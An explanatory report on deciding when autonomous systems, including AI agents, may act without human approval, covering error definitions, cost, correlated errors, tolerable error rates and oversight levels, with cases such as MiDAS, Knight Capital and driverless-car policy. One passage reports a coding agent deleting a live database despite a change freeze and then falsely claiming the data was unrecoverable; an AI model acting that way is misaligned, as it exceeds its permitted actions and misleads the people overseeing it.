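# Trusting autonomous systems that sometimes err: deciding when they may act unsupervised and measuring their reliability in use

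## What it means to let a system decide without supervision

An autonomous decision system chooses what to do in each case and then does it. Such systems grant refunds, block suspicious card payments, assess welfare claims and drive taxis. Some follow fixed rules and others use machine learning. A system operates unsupervised when its decisions take effect without a person approving them first, though people may review some of them later.

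Letting a system decide without supervision is narrower than giving it full autonomy. A program that pays refunds on its own is unsupervised in that one job and may have no other powers. AI agents are programs that carry out a task over several steps and can use tools such as a payment system. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for them, a fully autonomous agent would perform all tasks without oversight or control, and none is yet in operation. Autonomy also differs from capability, which is how well an agent scores on tests, because an organisation can leave a weak system unsupervised or closely control a strong one.

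No test can show that a system never errs. A system that handles a thousand test cases correctly may still be wrong once in every five thousand. Whoever lets a system act alone therefore accepts some errors, and has to ask what kinds of errors they will be, how often they will happen, whom they will affect, and how soon anyone will notice them.

### The refund agent and the effect of volume

Take an online shop, invented for the purpose, whose software agent decides refund requests. Its numbers stay fixed throughout.

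| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests decided each month | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1 percent, or 1,000 errors a month |
| Serious errors among the 1,000 | 10 |
| Cost of an ordinary error | $20 |
| Cost of a serious error | $20,000 |
| Cost of a person's attention to one case | $2 |

The error rate is the share of decisions, over a stated set of cases, that are wrong by a stated standard. A serious error is one whose harm exceeds a level the shop set in advance. For example, the agent might refund a wholesale customer's whole annual order because one pallet arrived broken.

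The expected number of errors is the error rate times the volume, here 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 a month. That is about 33 errors a day, with a serious one every three days. A clerk with the same error rates who handled 500 requests a month would make five errors a month and a serious one about every twenty months. If the shop halves the agent's error rate but sends it three times as many requests, monthly errors still rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

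Two hundred clerks with the same error rate would also make 1,000 errors between them, so this is not an objection to software in particular. But the clerks' mistakes would mostly have separate causes, whereas one fault in the agent can cause an error in every request of a certain kind. Errors that share a cause are called correlated errors, and they can all occur at once.

The cost of checking also changes with volume. Paying people to read every request would cost the shop $200,000 a month. The ten serious errors cost $200,000 and the other 990 cost $19,800, for a total of $219,800. The shop would spend nearly as much on checking as it loses to errors, before it knows how many of them the readers would catch.

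### Forms of supervision

Forms of supervision differ in how many cases a person reviews and in whether the review comes before or after the decision takes effect. If a clerk must approve each refund that an agent proposes, the money moves only after the clerk confirms it. If the clerk reviews refunds afterwards, the money moves at once. Reviewing every case takes the same amount of work either way, and with later review customers don't have to wait, but an error stands until someone reverses it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions and whose analysts can review and lift the blocks. Later review suits decisions that people can undo, such as blocking a payment, which can still go through an hour late. It is less suitable for refunds, because money refunded to a fraudster is probably gone for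 good.

Sampled checks cost less because people read only a share of the completed decisions. A random 1 percent of the refund agent's monthly output is 1,000 cases, which cost $2,000 to read and contain about ten errors. A serious error appears in the sample only once every ten months on average. The shop can use the sample to estimate roughly how often the agent errs, but the checks stop very few individual errors.

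Under intervention on alarm, a person steps in only when alerted. The agent may hand over a case instead of deciding it (escalation), or a separate rule may hold back any refund above a set amount. No one reviews an error that sets off no alarm. The last option is no supervision at all. For example, datos.gob.es describes a building climate control system that adjusts the temperature from its sensors without anyone's involvement.

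Engineers have ranked levels of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea work. The SAE levels of driving automation are a similar, well-known scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

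One system can operate at several of these levels at once. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. For about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve any action. People alone handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

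Requiring a person to approve each decision gives the strongest control in principle, because the person can stop an error before it does harm. It is also the first form of oversight to become unworkable as systems grow. IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents work through long sequences of them, and approval requirements should relax only as an agent demonstrates reliability.

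People have so far stayed closely involved in the work of most agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in pilot or ordinary use between April and November 2025. Of these agents, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, so the figure is a rough guide to practice at that time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different kind of data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude classify nearly a million single actions by agents running on its service. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic could not see what its customers did with the results, so the true share with human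 review may be higher.

An organisation may have less supervision over a system than the presence of a person suggests. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2017, the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. Where people rely that heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to presume that the decisions are automated and to design its oversight accordingly.

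### Unscripted cases

Unscripted cases are those that nobody included in the rules, the training data or the tests. They matter most when no person approves the decision, because a clerk who meets a strange request can stop and ask. The EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw. It cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky.

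Assuming that a system will hand over the cases it cannot handle is just as risky. The EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still go ahead, particularly if its designers gave it no explicit way to defer to a person. A welfare system should pass a claim to a person when income records contradict the declared income, but it will do so only if someone built in both the check and the handover. The refund agent's 1 percent likewise describes only the requests on which the shop measured it, and a new kind of fraud or a product recall may bring requests unlike those.

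### Accuracy, reliability and trust

Accuracy is the share of decisions a system gets right, so the refund agent's accuracy is 99 percent. Reliability, in the definition Pan and colleagues take from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The same system can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the length of the period and what counts as a failure. If the refund agent's errors fall independently, the chance that it handles 100 requests in a row without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and it has almost no chance of going a whole day without one. If only serious errors count as failures, the chance of a day without a failure is about 72 percent.

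*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Robustness means performance holds up when wording, tools or data formats change. Predictability means the system's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means failures do limited harm.

Their measure of consistency shows whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, which accuracy leaves out. For each task they estimate the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while another fails at random one time in ten on every task. Both have an accuracy of 90 percent, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. The shop can learn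 which requests the first agent fails on and send them to people, but it can't do this for the second because its failures are random.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly. In the benchmark that simulates airline customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, although the newest models broke rules less often. That benchmark has only 26 usable tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the result is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes an agent handling refunds tends to make than of how often it makes them.

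The researchers also kept safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. The refund agent's 990 ordinary errors and ten serious ones fit this pattern.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads an assistant's code before using it will catch some of its mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfections. When the output is the final action, no one can catch an error first. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

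Trust, unlike accuracy and reliability, is an attitude of the system's users, and their behaviour gives some sign of it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as trust building gradually, but acknowledges that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked.

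Such figures show how much people rely on a system, but not whether that reliance is justified. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. A manager who has seen no problems for three months may trust the refund agent more than before, even though its error rate has not changed.

### From pilot to production

A pilot is a limited trial on chosen cases, watched closely and usually with a person able to step in. Production is ordinary use at full volume, on whatever cases arrive. Surveys often count both as "deployed", as Pan and colleagues do, so a high deployment figure need not mean that many systems work alone. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) separates them. Among the financial firms that responded, 52 percent were adopting AI agents (29 percent were still piloting them and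 23 percent were at more mature stages). In the same survey, 55 percent of firms named the loss of human oversight as a top risk of AI.

Someone has to decide, with incomplete evidence, whether the refund agent may pay or refuse refunds without a clerk's approval, for which requests, and with what checks afterwards. Someone else may later have to judge whether that decision was sound given what the shop knew at the time.

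The shop first has to define which errors count, estimate what they cost, and set an error rate that it and its customers can tolerate. It then has to learn how many cases it takes to show that serious errors are rare, why a good pilot may mislead, and how many errors human reviewers actually catch. With that evidence, it can choose which requests the agent may handle alone and withdraw supervision in stages. Once the agent is live, the shop has to measure its errors and compare them with those of people doing the same work, as has been done for driverless taxis on public roads. It also needs a plan for what to do when it discovers a serious error.

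## Which errors count and what they cost

An error rate of 1 percent means little without a written definition of an error. Two auditors who read the same refund decisions should count the same number of errors, which requires a definition that settles the points on which careful people differ.

### Writing an error definition

Suppose a customer sends a faked photograph of a broken lamp, and the refund agent pays because the shop's policy accepts a photograph as proof. An auditor who checks the decision against the policy marks it right, while one who checks it against what happened marks it wrong. The shop can use either standard, but it has to choose one and say what evidence the auditors may look at. Checking against the policy shows whether the agent follows its instructions, but bad instructions cost the shop just as much, and auditors can find those only by checking the facts.

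The error rate also depends on its denominator. If the agent takes five actions per request, such as looking up the order and issuing the payment, its 1,000 monthly errors come to 1 percent of requests, 0.2 percent of actions, or about 1.4 errors an hour. A rate per request suits comparisons between the agent and clerks, and a rate per hour shows how much harm builds up before anyone steps in.

The shop needs to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, because a single error rate hides the difference between them. The shop loses money when the agent wrongly approves a request, but a wrongful refusal harms the customer, and the shop may never hear about it. If the agent refuses 2,000 requests in a month and 600 of those refusals are wrong, then 30 percent of its refusals are wrong, even if 99 percent of all its decisions are right.

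An agent that works in several steps can also do harm before reaching a correct result. It might send a customer's address to a stranger, then pay the right refund. Auditors who look only at the outcome will record a success. The definition of an error should therefore list the actions that count as errors however the task ends, and auditors should read the agent's log as well as its decision.

Severity classes have to be defined before any results come in, because afterwards the people responsible for the agent have a reason to call a serious error ordinary. The classes should also depend on what the agent put at risk rather than on the final loss. If the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account and the bank recovers it the next day, the agent has still made a serious error. Judging errors by the final loss would let luck and quick work by staff make the agent look safer than it is.

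The shop might then define an error as follows. A decision is an error if it departs from the refund policy in force that day, judged on the information in the case file. A request also counts as an error if the agent disclosed personal data or altered another customer's order while handling it. Auditors count at most one error per request and record wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. An error is serious if it puts more than $5,000 at risk, for the shop or the customer, whether or not anyone gets the money back.

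To test the wording, two auditors can mark the same 1,000 requests separately. Their overall agreement is a poor guide because errors are rare. If each auditor flags ten requests and none are the same, they still agree on the other 980, or 98 percent. The shop should measure agreement only on requests that at least one of them flagged. If both flagged six of the same requests, there are 14 such requests, and the auditors agree on 43 percent of them. The other eight show where the wording is unclear.

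### What the MiDAS error rates measured

Loose definitions make even a notorious failure hard to measure. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let an automated system, MiDAS, decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in a ruling on whether claimants could sue the agency's contractors. When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It found intentional fraud if the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It also found intentional fraud if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied any intent. The software could not judge intent. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and it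 could intercept tax refunds and garnish wages.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state had reviewed some of them and found 93 percent of those wrong. Nothing shows that the reviewed cases were typical, but if they were, nearly 50,000 accusations were false. Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, citing a review second-hand, reports that 85 percent of the 40,195 cases the algorithm decided alone were wrong. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 residents.

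These figures count different things. One person could receive several findings. A professor who had complained to the US Department of Labor told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send a claimant five or six notices and then accuse the claimant of fraud over each. Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they should be compared with the share of the refund agent's refusals that are wrong, not with its 1 percent figure, which covers all decisions.

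Whether a finding counts as an error also depends on the standard of correctness. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that she had reported a wrong amount but said it was a mistake. She later signed a consent judgment admitting fraud. An auditor who asks only whether her report was false will mark the finding right, but the case is harder if the auditor asks whether she meant to deceive the agency. The definition would then have to state how much weight to give the judgment.

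### Expected cost and rare large losses

The expected cost of errors is the number of errors in each severity class times their average cost, summed over the classes. For the refund agent, this gives the monthly total of $219,800. The ten serious errors are 1 percent of all errors but cause about 91 percent of that loss. Preventing one of them saves $20,000, which is more than preventing all of that month's ordinary errors would save.

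The shop can therefore lose more money even as its error rate falls. Suppose an update cuts ordinary errors from 990 to 490 but raises serious ones from 10 to 20. The error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.51 percent, but the monthly loss rises from $219,800 to $409,800.

The $20,000 figure is an average, and averages are unreliable when severity has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose that 99 of every 100 serious errors cost $10,000 each and the other costs $1,010,000. The average is still $20,000, but at ten serious errors a month, the shop has a 55 percent chance of going six months without one of the largest errors. Its records would then show an average of $10,000, half the true figure, and nothing in them would indicate that this was too low.

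Some loss distributions make the average even harder to estimate. In the Pareto distribution, a common model of large losses, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of −α. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the average of past losses settles very slowly. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate. A real shop can't lose an infinite amount, but one new loss may still outweigh all its earlier ones. The shop should therefore also calculate the most the agent could lose, by multiplying the largest refund the agent can pay by the number of refunds it can pay before someone stops it.

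In October 2011, a trading desk at the US brokerage Knight Capital mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On August 1, 2012, a fault in another of Knight's automated systems cost it more than $460 million, about 60 times as much. Knight had responded to the first loss by addressing that particular problem, and the SEC faulted it for not examining its controls more broadly.

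### Time to detection and reversibility

The damage from an error depends on how severe it is when it happens, how long it continues, and how much of it people can undo. For an error that keeps doing damage, the total loss is roughly the loss per hour times the hours until it stops, minus whatever the organisation recovers.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. That server still held a disused program, which a setting in the new software switched back on. The program no longer tracked how many shares it had bought or sold for each order, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails pointing to the fault before the market opened, starting about an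 hour and a half earlier. Knight hadn't set these e-mails up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the firm had no procedure for such an incident and kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off the same fault there. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Because a fault can continue after staff notice it, the shop should estimate separately how long it would take to notice a fault in the refund agent and how long it would then take to halt payments.

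The Replit incident of July 2025 shows why reversibility should be estimated separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he recovered manually. This account rests on Lemkin's posts and a public reply from Replit's chief executive, and no court or regulator has established the facts.

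This error was serious because of what the agent put at risk, though it might count as minor if judged only by the final loss. The agent's false answer about recovery was a second error that could have made the first one permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database. The agent also produced messages about having panicked, but such text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and announced automatic separation of development and production databases and better tools for restoring data.

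Returning money taken in error doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) recounts how the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It voided its finding at the end of September, almost ten months after the demand, and returned his money. Patti Jo Cahoo, another claimant, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, about four months before the agency issued a new decision in her fraud case.

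### Correlated errors

Two systems can average the same number of serious errors a month but have very different worst months. If the refund agent's serious errors are independent, the monthly number varies around ten with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about three.

Now suppose that only five serious errors a month arise independently, but in one month out of twenty, on average, a shared fault adds another hundred, perhaps because the agent misreads a new invoice format from wholesale customers. The long-run average is still ten a month, because a hundred extra errors in one month out of twenty adds an average of five a month.

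| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average serious errors a month | 10 | 10 |
| Serious errors in a typical month | about 10 | about 5 |
| Serious errors in the worst month of twenty | about 16 or more | about 105 |
| Cost of serious errors in that month | $320,000 or more | $2.1 million |
| Standard deviation of monthly cost | $63,000 | $440,000 |

The expected cost is identical, but the shared fault makes monthly losses about seven times as variable. There is also a 54 percent chance that the fault doesn't occur for a whole year, and in such a year the shop would see only about half its true rate of serious errors.

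Even a very weak correlation between decisions can greatly increase the variance of the number of errors. If *n* decisions each have a chance *p* of being a serious error, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. In the shared-fault example, ρ is only about 0.0005, but with 100,000 decisions that multiplies the variance by nearly 50.

People's errors can also be correlated if they follow the same bad rule. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Government Technology reported that about 28,000 findings with human involvement had a lower error rate than the fully automated ones, but still a significant one. Adding a person to the process helps less when that person has to apply the faulty rule.

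A shared cause does make errors easier to correct. Once the shop finds the fault, it can fix every copy of the agent at once and search its records for each customer affected, whereas two hundred clerks with different bad habits would have to be corrected individually.

### Who pays

The expected-cost calculation depends on whose costs it includes. The agency collected penalties from MiDAS's false findings, which the testimony in Maryland described as a windfall. If the agency had counted only its own losses, these errors would have looked profitable. The refund agent's wrongful refusals also benefit the shop, on a smaller scale, because it keeps the customer's money.

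The law can shift some of that cost back to the operator. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him and that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The sum is trivial for an airline, but liability could add up because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

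Compensation may reach only some of the people harmed. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for money damages when it violated their right to due process. The state later settled with about 3,000 people for $20 million (University of Michigan, 2024). An earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), which excluded many whose money it had taken earlier.

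Suppliers don't necessarily help pay for a system's errors. The federal court allowed Michigan claimants to pursue the companies that had helped build MiDAS, but it had not found those companies liable. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund, which is much less than a promise to cover whatever an agent destroys. Knight bore its own trading loss and also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

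Insurance may cover less of the remainder than operators expect. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. The definition in its *Exclusion* (2025) includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. That would include a refund agent built on a language model, but probably not MiDAS, which used fixed rules. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. Mistaken refunds are none of these, so the shop probably could not have claimed for them under a general liability policy even without the exclusion.

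National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader, "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites a count of 4,078 filing records for AI exclusions, 97 percent of them in types of cover that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. These filings don't show how many customers' policies contain the exclusions, and existing cyber, property and professional policies may still pay for some AI losses (Jones Day, 2026).

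Letting an agent act unsupervised can also complicate insurance claims. A company's insurance for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the law firm Stewarts. If a clerk approves a bad refund, the clerk's mistake may count as that act. If the agent pays the refund alone, the claimant may have to show that the shop was wrong to deploy the agent or failed to control it.

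Some insurers now sell cover written for AI. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. It is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. It may also cover misdirected transactions, which are closest to the refund agent's serious errors. Before relying on such a policy, the shop would need to check whether it pays when the agent acted within its authority but decided wrongly, and whether a hundred errors from one fault count as one incident or a hundred.

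## Setting the error rate that can be tolerated

Before an organisation lets a system decide unsupervised, it has to set the highest error rate it will accept. Like the severity classes, this limit should be set before any results come in. It can be based on how well people do the same work, on a fixed number, or on what it would cost to reduce errors further. The same system can pass one of these standards and fail another.

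### Comparing the refund agent with clerks

Suppose the shop's clerks get 2 percent of refund requests wrong, twice the agent's rate, but make 5 serious errors per 100,000 requests, half as many as the agent. Their pay comes to $2 a request.

| Per month (100,000 requests) | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of ordinary errors | $39,900 | $19,800 |
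| Cost of serious errors | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost of errors | $139,900 | $219,800 |
| Clerks' pay | $200,000 | none |
| Total cost | $339,900 | $219,800 |

The shop's agent makes half as many errors as people, but its errors cost $79,900 more a month. It avoids 1,005 ordinary errors, which saves $20,100, but makes five additional serious errors, which cost $100,000.

Adding the clerks' pay reverses the result and makes the agent $120,100 a month cheaper, not counting what it costs to run. If the agent's overall error rate stays at 1 percent, it can make up to six serious errors a month before its errors cost more than the clerks'. When the shop also counts the pay it saves, the agent can make up to 16 and still be cheaper.

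The saving and the harm may go to different people. If customers bear half the cost of all errors, replacing the clerks with the agent makes the shop $160,050 a month better off and its customers $39,950 worse off. The shop could compensate them in full and still gain $120,100, but it would first have to identify the customers harmed, including those it wrongly refused and never hears from.

An average can also hide harm to one group of customers. Suppose 5 percent of requests come from people who write in a second language, and 400 of the agent's 1,000 errors affect them. The error rate on their requests is 8 percent. If the clerks made errors at the same rate for everyone, these customers now face four times as many errors as before, even though the overall rate has halved.

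### The average person and the careful person

The simplest human standard requires a system to do at least as well as the average person doing the same work. Organisations often have the data to estimate that average. A system that beats it will reduce total harm if it takes over a typical share of the work and the comparison accounts for how severe the errors are.

However, the average includes people whose performance nobody would accept as a standard. Suppose drunk or distracted drivers cover 5 percent of all miles and crash 11 times as often per mile as everyone else. If the other drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 1.5. A driverless car that is 10 percent safer than average has a rate of 1.35, so a sober, attentive driver who switches to it becomes 35 percent more likely to crash. The car would have to be a third safer than average to match that driver.

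British law therefore uses a stricter comparison. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to set the standard at that level and no higher. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a higher standard would go beyond a planned UN regulation and delay the safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed level unambitious, given what the vehicles can do.

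A careful and competent driver is hard to define exactly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British department described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and rejected a numerical target for now. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, police collision records are incomplete, and crash figures arrive only after the vehicles are on the road.

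*How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), based on 50 interviews with people who develop or research the cars, describes a similar divide between showing safety through statistics and building it into the design. Testers can check how vehicles drive before release, but the department has to assume that vehicles that drive like careful people will crash as rarely as careful people do. This assumption is uncertain because the department expects automated vehicles to introduce some risks that human drivers don't.

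For refunds, the shop could ask well-trained clerks to decide a set of requests without time pressure and use their error rate as the standard. This would exclude mistakes that clerks make because they are new or rushed. The shop would also be holding the agent to a standard that its own staff don't meet on an ordinary day, and it would have to decide whether to keep a worse human service while the agent improves.

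### A fixed number

An absolute target sets a limit that doesn't depend on how well people perform. In civil aviation, American and European regulators require any failure that could cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which they define in their guidance as about one per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each type of failure, so the total allowed for a whole aircraft is higher.

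The number comes partly from experience. According to European guidance, serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They divided that allowance among an assumed hundred types of catastrophic failure, which gives one per billion hours for each.

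A fixed target is clear, and it works even where no person does a comparable job. But it is set without considering how much it costs to reach or what people will use in the meantime. A limit of one serious error per billion makes sense when hundreds of people could die, but it makes little sense for the shop's refunds. If the shop allowed one per billion requests, it would expect one every 833 years, and serious errors would cost it about $2 a month on average. At one per million they would cost about $2,000 a month, so the stricter limit would be worth at most that much to the shop.

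The shop could choose a looser target, such as one serious error per 100,000 requests. It would still have to decide whether to limit the error rate or the monthly total, because a fixed rate allows more errors as the volume grows. A limit on the total would require the agent to become more reliable as it takes on more work.

### Reasonable practicability and lowest total cost

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mining death, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

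Suppose an extra check on large refunds would cost the shop $30,000 a month and prevent one serious error a month that would lose it $20,000. A shop that wanted the lowest total cost would reject the check. Under the legal test, the shop would probably have to adopt it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The shop could refuse the check if it cost $400,000 a month, which is 20 times the benefit.

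The advantage of this standard is that the tolerated error rate falls as safeguards get cheaper. An operator can't stop improving a system just because it has passed a threshold. But nobody can say in advance what error rate the standard permits, and the operator usually supplies the cost estimates. The standard could also excuse a very high risk if no affordable precaution exists. For this reason, British safety regulators combine it with an upper limit, above which they normally treat a risk as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce.

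Under the lowest-cost standard, the shop adds up the costs of errors, prevention and labour, and chooses the arrangement with the smallest total. This makes the trade-offs visible and can include benefits such as faster refunds. But it counts a dollar lost by a customer the same as a dollar saved by the shop, and it requires a price for every harm, including injury and death. The result also depends on which arrangements the shop compares. If it considers only giving every refund to clerks or every refund to the agent, it would miss the option of giving clerks just the largest refunds, which might cost less than either.

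### The case for releasing driverless cars early

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the United States should allow driverless cars once they are moderately safer than human drivers, because people will keep dying in ordinary crashes while the country waits for better technology.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model used to compare three policies, which would allow driverless cars on sale when they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. A user enters assumptions about how much people will travel, how fast they will adopt driverless cars, how safe driverless and conventional cars will become, and whether older driverless cars can be upgraded. The model then estimates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars. It doesn't predict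 which assumptions will prove right.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. By a rough calculation, driverless cars that were 10 percent safer and did 10 percent of the driving would have prevented about 1 percent of those deaths, or 370. Cars that were 90 percent safer and did 80 percent of the driving would have prevented 72 percent, or about 26,600. Releasing driverless cars early therefore saves few lives at first, and its main benefit is that the larger savings come sooner.

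RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two scenarios:

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. The researchers ran 500 scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10 percent policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they explored over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In many cases, it saved more than half a million extra lives.

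These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that driverless cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because developers learn from the situations the cars meet. If developers could learn as much from test fleets and simulation, fewer lives would be lost by waiting. The other is that people don't abandon the technology after early crashes. The early-release scenario allows for slower adoption, over 40 years instead of 30, but not for a halt. If a public backlash kept the cars off the road for 20 years, early release would lose most of its advantage. Kalra acknowledged that such a backlash might cause the greatest loss of life, and suggested that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced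 the work.

Total deaths also depend on how far people travel. A car that is 10 percent safer per mile causes about as many deaths as before if its convenience leads people to travel 11 percent further. The model lets users vary the amount of travel, but a safety threshold per mile does not control it.

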